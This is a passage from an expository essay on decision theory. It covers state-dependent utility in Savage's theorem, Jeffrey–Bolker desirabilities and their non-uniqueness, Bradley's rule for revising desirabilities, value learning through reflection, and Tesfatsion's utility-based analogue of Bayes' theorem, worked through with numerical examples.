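All three men give twice as much weight to a dollar won if she lives as to a dollar won if she dies. There is a general recipe for constructing such cases. Choose any positive number $a(s)$ for each state, multiply the probability of the state by it, and divide the utilities in that state by it:

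$$Q(s)=\frac{P(s)\,a(s)}{\sum_t P(t)\,a(t)},\qquad w(x,s)=\frac{u(x,s)}{a(s)}$$

Dividing by the sum in the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It also divides every act's expected utility by the same number, so the ranking of acts does not change. Setting *a* to 1 for success and 1/2 for failure turns the first row of the table into the second.

Savage's theorem picks out the second row, and Mrs Smith would conclude that her husband is more hopeful than he is. His preferences satisfy all of the axioms, so they give no warning of the mistake. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* traces the problem to an implicit assumption in the theorem, that a prize has the same utility in every state. The axioms do not imply this, and infinitely many priors are consistent with the same preferences. (Richard Jeffrey's decision theory also leaves probabilities and utilities undetermined,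 but for a different reason.)

More evidence would not help the observer. Suppose an encouraging scan is twice as likely if the operation will succeed. After such a scan, the first man's probability of success rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the second man's from 2/3 to 4/5. Both now give a dollar won if the patient lives four times the weight of a dollar won if she dies, so they still agree about every bet. Savage's result about evidence holds for each man, since only his probabilities have changed, but the observer can't tell what those probabilities were.

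The inspector's decision about a batch was similarly ambiguous because it depended only on the product of her odds and her cost ratio. Watching her make other decisions would help separate the two only if something, such as a pound, had the same value to her whether the batch was good or bad.

Baccelli's other versions of the story cause different problems. In one, Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, so *x* dollars would have a utility of √*x* instead of *x*. The event he prefers to bet on then depends on the prize. Failure has a probability of 0.5, and some other event, which can occur only if she lives, has a probability of, say, 0.1. For a $100 prize, a bet on failure has an expected utility of 5 and a bet on the other event has 10. For a $9 prize, the expected utilities are 1.5 and 0.9. His preferences therefore break one of Savage's state-independence axioms, even though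 his beliefs are definite.

If his wife's death would make him turn to prayer and dislike money, he violates the other state-independence axiom, and his bets suggest that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event. If her death would devastate him so much that nothing mattered any more, he satisfies every axiom but doesn't care how much money he would win if she died. Savage's theorem then gives her death a probability of 0, even though he thinks she is as likely to die as to survive.

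Savage replied that Aumann had misdescribed the consequences, and that Mr Smith's prize is "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", rather than just $50. The defender of fixed utilities made the same move with final outcomes, but here it creates a problem. Savage's theorem needs preferences over every assignment of prizes to states, including one that gives Mr Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in the state where it fails. Baccelli objects to these impossible assignments, and adds that the redescription rules out state-dependent utility, even though insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

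The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking Mr Smith about imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities. In two such lotteries, his wife has a 1/3 chance of living and a 2/3 chance of dying. The first pays him $100 only if she lives, and the second only if she dies. If money is worth half as much to him when she dies, he is indifferent between the lotteries, since each $100 prize contributes 33.3 to his expected utility. From this indifference, the theorist infers that money is worth twice as much to him if she lives. His real bets also give a dollar twice as much weight if she lives, so dividing the ratio of weights by the ratio of values gives even odds, which is what he believes.

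The method works for every version except the devastated husband, whose beliefs it cannot fully recover, though it can distinguish him from a man who is certain that his wife will live. But it requires preferences that no choice could reveal. Mr Smith can imagine how he would choose if he thought her chance of survival was 1/3, but Karni and Schmeidler's theorem also requires him to compare lotteries in which her chances differ, and a Bayesian agent acts on only one set of beliefs at a time. Baccelli argues that any complete solution will have to go beyond choices in some similar way.

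Some theorists prefer not to separate utility from prior. The statistician Herman Rubin looked for a consistent alternative to Bayesian decision theory and in 1987 set out axioms as weak as he could make them. He found that an agent who obeys them must still maximise a weighted total of her utilities in the different states. But the axioms do not separate utility from prior, and the weights need not be probabilities. The weighted total is enough to predict much of what people do, but Mrs Smith can't use it to work out what her husband believes or how much he would still care about money without her. His utilities can be outputs of his choices only if someone first assumes how they vary between states.

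### Does utility explain preference?

Even if the numbers were unique, philosophers would disagree about what they measure. Constructivists hold that a utility function only summarises an agent's preferences. Economists, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes them, usually take preference as basic and read the expected-utility rule as an implicit definition of utility. On this view, it would be circular to explain that the walker leaves her umbrella at home because she puts a high utility on walking unencumbered. Realists accept this explanation and hold that her utilities are psychological facts that help produce her preferences and may justify them. They think the standard gamble measures these utilities much as a thermometer measures heat.

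Realists can point out that a theorem about how someone can be represented establishes nothing about what is going on inside her. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. In their main example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his own preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, even though his values have completely changed.

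A constructivist may doubt that such a state is possible, since a desire that has no effect on preference hardly seems to be a desire. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this assumes a link between preference and desire that the theorem does not establish. If the link is an empirical claim, they think the evidence is against it. They cite David Christensen's argument that beliefs and desires are tied to emotions as well as to preferences. People who know that cockroaches are harmless will still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. People also give in to temptations they know are bad for them. This looks like a failure to maximise expected utility, but nobody whose utilities are defined by orderly preferences could fail in that way. If the link is a stipulation, Meacham and Weisberg consider the resulting view uninteresting, because it no longer concerns people's actual beliefs and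 desires.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires should treat the preferences in decision theory as behavioural, as economists do.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the realist reading, which he calls mentalistic, for describing how people choose, but argues that a theory of how they ought to choose needs the constructivist reading. The woman in the standard gamble shows why someone might think so. Suppose her satisfaction with money is proportional to the amount, so that $25 satisfies her a quarter as much as $100, but she dislikes risk and therefore values $25 as highly as an even chance of $100. Her preferences obey all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and give $25 a utility of 0.5. A constructivist will say that she is maximising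 expected utility. A realist who identifies utility with satisfaction gives $25 a utility of 0.25 and has to say that she isn't. He then needs to explain what is wrong with her choices without appealing to the axioms, because she obeys them.

Meacham and Weisberg accept that representation theorems cannot justify the rule for a realist. They would defend the rule the way moral philosophers defend principles, by weighing its advantages and comparing its implications with considered intuitions about cases. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* instead treats probabilities and utilities as primitive and builds on dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one option to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some.

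The constructivist has a different difficulty in advising people. If utility is just a measure of preference, an agent can use decision theory to guide her actions only to a certain extent, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality* observes. The traveller whose utility for Bangkok was 3/4 should take an 80 per cent chance of Bangkok over an even chance of Cardiff. If she finds she would rather have the chance of Cardiff, a constructivist can tell her that her preferences conflict, but consistency alone doesn't determine whether she should change her mind about the new gamble or the old one. A realist can say that one of the two preferences misrepresents how much she wants to see Bangkok, and that she should try to find out which.

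Finding out would be learning a value, and only the realist can describe it that way. For a constructivist, an agent who revises a preference has a new utility function, and the old one was not mistaken. But the realist needs preferences steady enough to measure, and Schwarz notes that people often demand much more to sell a thing than they would have paid to buy it. He also points out that philosophers can treat giving up a thing and not buying it as different outcomes. This makes the two prices consistent, but the theorist now needs a utility for each outcome where one used to be enough.

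## Jeffrey's desirabilities: values that move with the evidence

Savage kept acts, states and prizes separate, so evidence about the state of the world could leave the utility of every prize unchanged. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this separation in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. In his theory, acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and the agent gives each a probability and a desirability. She can assign a desirability to "it will rain tomorrow" as well as to "I take the job", even though she can't control the rain.

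The desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities:

$$Des(A)=\sum_w u(w)\,P(w\mid A)$$

Each *w* is a complete way the world might be, and so a final outcome. Richard Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, describes desirability as how good it would be to learn that something is true, rather than how good it would be to make it true. Desirability is an average, so it depends on the agent's probabilities as well as her utilities.

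### A job and a school

Suppose a woman has been offered a job with long hours. Her son is about to start at the local school, and she doesn't know whether it is good. If she takes the job, she will rely heavily on the school. The table gives her utility for each case, with its probability in brackets.

| | The school is good | The school is not good |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 10 (0.3) | 0 (0.2) |
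| Turn it down | 6 (0.3) | 5 (0.2) |

Jeffrey's theory requires probabilities for her own choices, here 0.5 each. Taking the job has a desirability of (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.5 = 6, and turning it down has a desirability of (0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 5) / 0.5 = 5.6, so she prefers to take it. An inspector's report then makes her certain that the school is not good. The desirability of taking the job falls to 0 and that of turning it down falls to 5. She now prefers to turn it down, although none of the four utilities in the table has changed.

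The general rule takes one line to derive. When she learns *E*, each probability $P(w\mid A)$ becomes $P(w\mid A\wedge E)$, so her new desirability for *A* is

$$Des_E(A)=\sum_w u(w)\,P(w\mid A\wedge E)$$
$$=Des(A\wedge E)$$

Jeffrey preferred a scale on which a tautology, such as "the school is good or it isn't", has a desirability of 0, because learning what is already certain is no news. In the table's units, the tautology starts at 5.8, the average of all four cases. Subtracting 5.8 leaves desirabilities of 0.2 for taking the job and −0.2 for turning it down. After the report the average is 2.5, so they become −2.5 and 2.5. On this scale the new desirability of *A* is $Des(A\wedge E)-Des(E)$.

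Both scales put turning the job down 5 points ahead. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, compares arguing over them to arguing over whether temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and credits the point to Jeffrey. Suppose two unrelated pieces of good fortune are worth $5 each to someone. If she already has one, she should pay $5 for the other, which fits the scale that moves its zero. If we ask instead how happy she would be with both, the answer is $10, which fits the scale that doesn't. (Some critics of David Lewis's argument about desire and belief make this choice central to their reply.)

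As with the walker's forecast, the woman learned from the report only which column of the table she was in. Her desirabilities for the two options are outputs, but the utilities in the table are inputs, and the evidence did not change them.

Her estimate for the job also meets the martingale condition. Before reading the report, she gave the job's desirability a 0.6 chance of rising to 10 and a 0.4 chance of falling to 0, which averages to her estimate of 6. The two match because she thought her choice had no bearing on the quality of the school. If taking the job were evidence about the school, the job's present desirability could differ from the average of its later ones. The product of probability and desirability would still equal the average of its later values, because $P(A)\,Des(A)$ is a sum over the cases in which *A* is true.

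### Nesov's two measures

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov treated this product as a second measure alongside probability in a post on a rationality forum. He called it "shouldness", and it is usually written *Q*. For *Q* to behave like a probability, the utilities must be positive and average 1. Adding 4.2 to each of the woman's utilities and then dividing by 10 meets both conditions without changing her preferences.

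| Case | *P* | Rescaled utility | *Q* = *P* × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, good school | 0.3 | 1.42 | 0.426 |
| Job, bad school | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.084 |
| No job, good school | 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.306 |
| No job, bad school | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.184 |

The desirability of any proposition is then a ratio of two measures:

$$Des(A)=\frac{Q(A)}{P(A)}$$

The ratio of *Q* to *P* is 0.51 / 0.5 = 1.02 for taking the job and 0.49 / 0.5 = 0.98 for turning it down. When the woman learns that the school is bad, she can condition both measures by the ordinary rule. Her *Q* for taking the job becomes 0.084 / 0.268, or about 0.31, and her *P* stays at 0.5, so the ratio falls to about 0.63. The ratio for turning it down rises to about 1.37, and she again prefers to turn it down.

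These figures aren't the 0.42 and 0.92 in the table, because conditioning both measures changes the unit:

$$\frac{Q(A\mid E)}{P(A\mid E)}=\frac{Des(A\wedge E)}{Des(E)}$$

Jeffrey's scale subtracts the desirability of the evidence, and Nesov's divides by it. Division preserves the ranking only if the desirability of the evidence is positive. On a scale where the tautology is at 0, the bad school has a desirability of −3.3 in the original units, and dividing by a negative number would reverse the ranking.

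In Nesov's form, *Q* carries the utilities and changes by Bayes' rule, but the woman keeps the utility function she started with. The two cases still possible after the report had utilities of 0.42 and 0.92, and conditioning divides both by 0.67, which is a positive linear transformation. Both measures respond to the same evidence about the school but not to evidence about how much a good school matters, so Nesov's form does not supply the missing rule for learning values.

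### Mixing probability and desirability

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory in 1966. His main axiom, averaging, says that if an agent prefers *X* to *Y* and they can't both be true, she must rank "*X* or *Y*" between them. Another axiom, impartiality, makes it possible to infer probabilities from her preferences. Suppose she likes *X* and *Y* equally, and likes a third proposition *Z* less. If she also likes "*X* or *Z*" exactly as much as "*Y* or *Z*", then adding *Z* as an alternative lowers the value of both equally, so *X* and *Y* must be equally probable.

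The axioms guarantee a pair of measures, *P* and *Q*, whose ratio ranks propositions as she does. They don't guarantee a unique pair. A second pair represents the same preferences whenever

$$P'=cQ+dP,\qquad Q'=aQ+bP$$

with $ad-bc>0$, as long as *P*′ is positive for every possible proposition and equals 1 for the tautology. The new desirabilities are

$$Des'(A)=\frac{a\,Des(A)+b}{c\,Des(A)+d}$$

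This expression rises whenever $Des(A)$ rises, so every comparison stays the same. If *c* is 0, the change is an ordinary positive linear transformation and the probabilities don't change. Otherwise, part of what is utility in one description is probability in the other.

Take *P*′ to be halfway between the woman's *P* and *Q*, and leave *Q* as it is. The result describes a second woman:

| Case | First woman's probability | Her utility | Second woman's probability | Her utility |
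|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, good school | 0.3 | 1.42 | 0.363 | 1.17 |
| Job, bad school | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.142 | 0.59 |
| No job, good school | 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.303 | 1.01 |
| No job, bad school | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.192 | 0.96 |

The second woman is more hopeful about the school and thinks the stakes are lower. She also treats her own choice as evidence about the school, which she thinks is 72 per cent likely to be good if she takes the job and 61 per cent likely if she doesn't. Yet the two women rank all propositions in the same order, including each option, each case and each disjunction of cases. After the inspector's report, both turn down the job.

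In *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, Abram Demski draws the two measures as the coordinates of an arrow, so that the transformation becomes a rotation. In his example, a traveller must choose between two paths and thinks two worlds equally likely. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left path to a swamp worth −0.5. He should go left, for an expected utility of 0.25 instead of −0.25. After a 30-degree rotation he should still go left, but under his new probabilities, going left is evidence that he is in Right World, a stranger result than Demski had expected.

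Savage's theorem also left probabilities undetermined once we let the utility of a prize vary with the state, but the cause here is different. Von Neumann and Morgenstern ask the agent to compare gambles with any probabilities the theorist chooses. Jeffrey asks only how she ranks propositions given the probabilities she actually has, which provides less information. Demski counts this in Jeffrey's favour, arguing that real people are never asked to accept stated probabilities without question. A reader replied that Jaynes sensibly separated probabilities from utilities by first justifying probabilities through conditions on belief alone, then introducing utilities.

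Theorists can also restore uniqueness by adding assumptions. Bradley assumes that there is no limit to how good or bad propositions can be. Any value of *c* other than 0 would then give some proposition a negative probability, so *P* is fixed. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list other remedies, including James Joyce's, which adds the agent's judgements about which of two propositions is more probable. Those judgements would distinguish the two women, since only the second thinks that taking the job is evidence of a good school.

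The transformation relates two descriptions of one set of preferences at one time, so it is not a way of revising values. Each woman keeps her own four utilities when she conditions on the report. But when preferences are bounded, the transformation gives another reason, besides Mr Smith's bets, to doubt that a representation theorem can fully determine a utility function.

### Doing without utilities of complete worlds

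So far the desirability of a proposition has been an average of the utilities of complete worlds. Bolker's theorem instead assumes that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones without end, so the theory has no complete worlds or final outcomes. The agent ranks propositions directly, and averaging is a condition that her ranking must satisfy.

Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that this is an advantage. He criticizes a view he calls reductive utility, on which a rational agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, and her utility function gives each configuration a number that a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy. On this view, someone who cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have such a function,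 but easy to believe that they have expectations about propositions. People can think about tables and chairs without knowing what they are made of, and they can judge how good it would be to have a table.

He also thinks requiring computability excludes reasonable preferences. Suppose a man gets 10 units of utility if he ever presses a certain button and −10 if he never does. A program that reads his complete history can stop and print 10 when it finds the press. If he never presses the button, the program runs forever, since no finite stretch of history rules out a later press.

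The man can still update his expected utility. Suppose he initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. His expected utility is 0. If the first day passes without a press, the probability that he will ever press falls to 1/3 and his expected utility to about −3.3. If the second day also passes without a press, they fall to 1/5 and −6. He can calculate these values without evaluating an infinite history, and at every stage he can see that pressing the button now would be worth 10.

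A review published with the post accepts that defining a utility function on physical configurations is a real problem, because the agent would have to redefine it whenever her physics improved. But the reviewer thinks Jeffrey's framework offers only a hint of a solution. A complete one would specify the language in which the agent forms propositions, explain how she updates their desirabilities on her observations, and prove that the result gives useful guidance. The reviewer also doubts that uncomputable preferences are worth accommodating, and points out that the expectations can be uncomputable too. If the button gets pressed when a randomly chosen program halts, a computer can calculate the probability of any finite stretch of history, but not the probability that the button is ever pressed.

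The complaint about updating needs some qualification. If the agent already has a desirability for "I take the job and the school is bad", she can use $Des(A\wedge E)$ to update when she learns that the school is bad, whether or not there are complete worlds. This rule doesn't cover cases where she meets a concept for which she had no proposition, or where thinking about a proposition changes how much she values it. For those cases, Demski would look to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its guiding idea is that an agent may revise her expectations however she likes, as long as nobody can easily exploit them with a series of bets. He presents this as a sketch, with the technical details to follow.

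If Demski is right, there are no final outcomes whose utilities could stay the same or change, so the question whether final values change needs rewording. All of an agent's values are then expectations that she may revise, but revising them may not amount to learning. An expectation can usually be wrong because it estimates something, as a forecast estimates tomorrow's temperature. Demski has removed the function that the agent's desirabilities used to estimate, and being hard to exploit is a weaker standard than being correct. A man who comes to enjoy gambling might keep his expectations coherent throughout, so their coherence wouldn't show that he had learned gambling's value.

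### When a desirability itself shifts

Bradley comes closer to supplying the rule the reviewer wanted. His starting point is Jeffrey's treatment of evidence that leaves an agent uncertain. If the woman hears a rumour about the school instead of reading a report, she won't become certain of anything, but her probability that it is good may fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Jeffrey's rule keeps her probabilities conditional on each possibility and changes only the weights:

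$$q(X)=\sum_i p(X\mid E_i)\,q(E_i)$$

Here *p* and *q* are her old and new probabilities, and the $E_i$ are possibilities of which exactly one is true.

Bradley adds a matching rule for desirabilities. An agent's conditional desire for *X* given *E* is how much she now wants *X* on the supposition that *E* is true, which he measures as $v(X\wedge E)-v(E)$ when the tautology is at 0. In his example, a dinner guest prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. A phone call to the hosts settles the menu, and he should then adopt whichever conditional preference applies. If these conditional attitudes stay fixed while the probabilities and desirabilities of the possibilities themselves shift, the new desirability of any *X* must be

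$$w(X)=\sum_i \big[v(X\wedge E_i)+w(E_i)-v(E_i)\big]\,q(E_i\mid X)$$

where *v* is the old desirability and *w* the new one. The expression in brackets takes the old desirability of *X* together with $E_i$ and moves it by however much $E_i$ itself has moved.

After the rumour, the woman's desirability for taking the job is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, and for turning it down 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.3, so the rumour changes her mind. A good school is still worth 5.5 more to her than a bad one (8 against 2.5). Bradley's rule with the tautology at 0 would add the same constant to every desirability, to reflect that her prospects as a whole have become worse. He thinks desirabilities should respond this way when only probabilities have changed. For example, hearing what his head of department is planning shouldn't change how strongly a lecturer prefers teaching decision theory to teaching logic.

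But the formula also permits the possibilities to move by different amounts. Suppose the woman has heard no rumour, but thinks about the work itself and decides that it is less worthwhile than she had supposed. She lowers the desirability of taking the job from 6 to 5. Her attitudes given that she takes it, such as how much better a good school would then be than a bad one, stay the same. By the formula, the two cases in which she takes the job fall from 10 and 0 to 9 and −1, and the other two stay at 6 and 5. (Keeping the tautology's desirability fixed would add 0.5 to all four.) Turning the job down is now more desirable than taking it, by 5.6 to 5. The desirability of a good school also falls to 7.5 and that of a bad one to 2, although she has learned nothing about schools.

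The choice of scale that Schwarz considered harmless matters for this kind of change. If conditional desire for *X* given *A* were $v(A\wedge X)$, holding every conditional desire fixed would also hold $v(A)$ fixed, and the woman could never lower her opinion of the job in this way. Bradley describes someone who decides to get fit. She changes her attitude to a long walk to work, but not her attitude to phoning her mother on the way, supposing she walks. He concludes that a measure that makes this impossible must be wrong.

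The evening's reflection changed utilities in the table, which conditioning doesn't do. Whether it changed final values depends on how fully the table described the outcomes. Suppose the woman had always thought there was an even chance that the work was worthwhile. With a good school, she valued the job at 11 if the work was worthwhile and 9 if it wasn't. With a bad school, she valued it at 1 if the work was worthwhile and −1 if it wasn't. The averages are the 10 and 0 in the original table. If she then became certain that the work wasn't worthwhile, ordinary conditioning would produce the new figures, 9 and −1. If she instead had no such prior opinion and came to care less about that sort of work, the figures would be the same but her final values would have changed. Bradley's formula spreads the shift correctly in both cases but can't be used to tell them apart.

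Bradley claims only the more modest use. He distinguishes preference changes caused by changes in belief from "changes in tastes", and his paper covers only the first kind. The formula also takes the job's new desirability as an input. Once the woman has lowered that value to 5, the formula determines what else she must revise, but not whether 5 was reasonable. Like Jeffrey, Bradley regards such rules as aids to judgement, and he thinks judgement cannot be eliminated from practical reasoning.

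The condition that conditional attitudes stay fixed can also fail. Someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it will probably change more of her attitudes than the information alone would justify. Bradley proves that if an agent's conditional preferences stay the same, she must revise by his rule or be inconsistent. He finds the arguments that they ought to stay the same inconclusive, and suggests that the theorem may show when the rule applies rather than justify it.

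### Reflection as a source of better options

London and Mohseni use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to ask whether an evening like the woman's is worthwhile. Their agent starts with a coarse description of her options. Reflection splits an option into more specific versions she hadn't considered, and she then values each one.

London and Mohseni require her present desirability for an option to equal the average of the desirabilities she expects it to have after reflection, which is a martingale condition for value. Suppose the woman could do the job from the office or from home, and would be equally likely to do either if she accepted it without further thought. She expects to find, on reflection, that one arrangement is worth 9 to her and the other 3, but can't yet tell which. The job as a whole is worth 6 both before and after she reflects. But once she knows which arrangement suits her,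 she can choose it and get 9, so the evening is worth 3 units. London and Mohseni prove that reflecting on a best option always has positive expected value if the agent meets their condition and is uncertain enough about what she will find. Their result does for values what Good's theorem does for free evidence.

In their leading example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each at first sees only two options, sharing it or fighting over it. When they think about why they want it, the arborist realises she needs the seeds and the baker realises he needs the rind, so they can divide it in a way that leaves both better off than they expected. Neither has acquired a new aim, and in the terms used here, the arborist has learned a value. London and Mohseni say their results concern commitments that the agent already endorses and can specify more precisely, as distinct from experiences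 that transform a person.

This result depends heavily on the martingale condition, which London and Mohseni assume as a requirement of rationality. The condition also presupposes that all the valuations the woman might reach are on a common scale. Someone would violate it if she expected an evening's reflection to lower her opinion of the job whatever she thought about. But if she expected the evening to change what she cares about, she could reasonably keep her present opinion, like the man who expects to lose his taste for meat.

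## Tesfatsion's "Bayes' theorem" for utility

Bradley's formula spreads a new desirability through an agent's other attitudes, but the agent has to supply the new desirability herself. The economist Leigh Tesfatsion (1976), in *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, proposed a way to calculate new values for an agent's options from what happens to her. The agent takes the expected utility she gave each option beforehand and adds the utility it would have earned in the state that occurred:

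$$U_{n+1}(\theta)=U_n(\theta)+u(w_n,\theta)$$

Here *θ* is an option, which Tesfatsion calls a policy, and $w_n$ is the state in period *n*. The agent next chooses the policy with the highest total. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

$$V_{n+1}(\theta)\propto v(w_n\mid\theta)\,V_n(\theta)$$

where $V=e^U$ and $v=e^u$. This has the form of Bayes' theorem, with an exponentiated utility in place of the likelihood. The ranking of policies is the same either way, because a higher total always has a higher exponential.

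Bayesian methods for repeated decisions often needed more information and computation than anyone had, and many economic time series were hard to model convincingly. Revenues and costs were easier to work out, so Tesfatsion wanted a method that used them directly and kept the probabilities fixed after the first period.

### A merchant's weekly order

Tesfatsion's example is a merchant who regularly orders a perishable good without knowing the demand for it. Suppose the merchant pays £2 for each unit, sells it for £5, and throws away whatever is left at the end of the week. The merchant can order 1, 2 or 3 units, and thinks demand will be 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose also that the merchant's utility is her profit in pounds.

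| Order | Demand 1 | Demand 2 | Demand 3 | Expected utility | Score after a demand of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

She orders 2 in the first week. Demand turns out to be 3, so she adds the figures in the column for that demand to her expected utilities, and the best order moves from 2 to 3. If we exponentiate the scores and scale them to sum to 1, the weights on the three orders go from 0.08, 0.57 and 0.35 to 0.0005, 0.08 and 0.92.

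A merchant who started with equal scores would choose whatever would have earned the most last week. Tesfatsion compares this to maximum likelihood, the statistical method of picking the hypothesis that makes the data most probable.

### Assumptions and convergence

The rule assumes that the same policies and states are available every period, that the agent's choice doesn't affect which state occurs, and that switching policies costs almost nothing. The agent must also find out which state occurred. If the merchant orders 2 units and sells both, her sales don't tell her whether demand was 2 or 3, so she has to count the customers she turns away.

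Tesfatsion warned that an agent whose choices affect the state can keep switching policies forever. Suppose a guard keeps a score for each of two gates and watches the one with the higher score each night. A smuggler who knows her choice always uses the other gate, and each morning she adds a point to the gate he used. If the scores start nearly equal, she will switch gates every night and never catch him.

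Suppose there are finitely many policies and states, the utilities converge to a fixed function, and the probabilities of an agent who updates them fully come to match the observed frequencies. Tesfatsion proved that the rule then does well in the long run: the expected utility of the highest-scoring policy, calculated with those probabilities, approaches the best available. If one policy's expected utility stays above all the others' by some margin, its share of the exponentiated weight approaches 1. For example, if demand is 1, 2 and 3 in 10, 30 and 60 per cent of weeks, an order of 3 earns £6.50 on average and an order of 2 earns £5.50. The gap between their scores grows by about 1 a week, so the weight on an order of 2 shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 a week relative to an order of 3.

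### The same ranking from beliefs about demand

The merchant could have reached the same order by revising her beliefs. Suppose she doesn't know how often each level of demand occurs in the long run, and describes her uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for unknown proportions. It gives each level a positive weight, and her probability for that level next week is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Each week she adds 1 to the weight of the level she observed.

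Let the weights start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1. After a demand of 3 they are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.3, so her probabilities become 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65. The expected profits are now 3, 5.5 and 6.75, exactly half the scores in the table. In general, if $p_k$ is her first probability for a demand of *k*, and $n_k$ of the first *n* weeks had that demand, then

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k+n_k}{1+n}\,u(k,\theta)=\frac{U_{n+1}(\theta)}{1+n}$$

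The left side is the expected utility of an order after ordinary conditioning. The right side is the order's score divided by a number that is the same for every order, so the two methods rank the orders the same way if the utility function doesn't change. The merchant has learned about demand, but her desire for profit hasn't changed. The new numbers measure the instrumental value of each order.

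Tesfatsion (1982) found the two-outcome case of this equivalence in *A Dual Approach to Bayesian Inference and Adaptive Control*. Her investor decides how much of his capital to put into a venture that will either double the stake or lose it, and his utility is the logarithm of his capital. If the chance of success *p* is greater than 1/2, he should stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of his capital. Tesfatsion showed that her rule and Bayesian updating lead to the same stakes when the prior weights on success and failure add up to 1, but they can differ otherwise. If both weights are 1, a single success raises *p* from 1/2 to 2/3 under Bayesian updating and he stakes a third of his capital, whereas under her rule *p* rises to 3/4 and he stakes half.

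The total weight of the prior is the number of observations it counts for. If the merchant had begun with weights of 2, 5 and 3, an order of 2 would still have been ahead after a demand of 3, by 5.09 to 4.91. To get this result from Tesfatsion's rule, the merchant would have to multiply her first scores by ten before adding anything. Without that change, the rule gives all her earlier knowledge the same weight as one week's trade.

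An agent can also set the first scores directly, without assigning probabilities. In her 1976 paper, Tesfatsion argued that equal scores unambiguously represent indifference between policies, whereas statisticians had long struggled to find a prior that represents ignorance. But an agent can be indifferent between policies without being ignorant about the world. The merchant's three orders have the same expected profit if she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that demand will be 1 and a 40 per cent chance that it will be 3. If she started with equal scores, she would later make the same choices as if she had started with these beliefs.

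### Utilities that differ between periods

Tesfatsion also allowed the utility function to vary from period to period, which she said might reflect "fundamental changes in preferences over time". In such cases her rule can give different results from belief updating.

Suppose that before the second week the merchant comes to hate waste, so that each unsold unit reduces her utility by an extra 4 units. Given her new probabilities of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65, an order of 2 now has an expected utility of 5.1 and an order of 3 has 4.95, so she should order 2. But her scores are still 6, 11 and 13.5, because she calculated them with her old utilities, and by the rule she should order 3. If she recalculates the scores with her new utilities, orders of 2 and 3 score 10.2 and 9.9, twice their expected utilities, and the rule again agrees with belief updating. Similarly, in Tesfatsion's 1982 version, the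 investor values each past return at his present level of capital.

The convergence results still hold after early changes of this kind, because old utilities make up a shrinking share of the total once the new ones have settled. But the rule doesn't produce the extra 4 units. As with Bradley's formula, the merchant has to supply the new value herself, whether she has learned a value or changed one.

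She also needs commensurable utilities. Tesfatsion proved that applying the same positive linear transformation to every period's utilities leaves the best policy unchanged, but warned that the best policy may change if the transformations differ, and told the agent to fix her scale at the start. Suppose the merchant keeps her original utilities and demand in the second week is 1. Her scores become 9, 12 and 12.5, so she should order 3. If everything mattered twice as much to her that week, the scores would be 12, 13 and 11.5, and she should order 2. As with the farmer, her preferences would be the same with or without the doubling, so she can't use them to choose between the two calculations.

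Past periods can also need different weights because conditions have changed. Tesfatsion suggested that an investor facing seasonal returns might count only past periods from the same season, and could choose between weighting schemes by checking how well each had predicted the utility he actually got. This adjustment improves his estimate of the returns, but he takes the utilities he compares it with as given.

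### Exponential weights

In machine learning, a standard method for combining advice uses the same product. A learner gives each of several experts a weight and, after every round, multiplies it by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where *ℓ* is the expert's loss and *η* is a positive learning rate. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls the new weights a posterior. This is Tesfatsion's formula if the experts are policies, the loss is the negative of utility and *η* is 1. As *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) points out, the learner sees the whole loss function after each round, just as the merchant has to know what every order would have earned.

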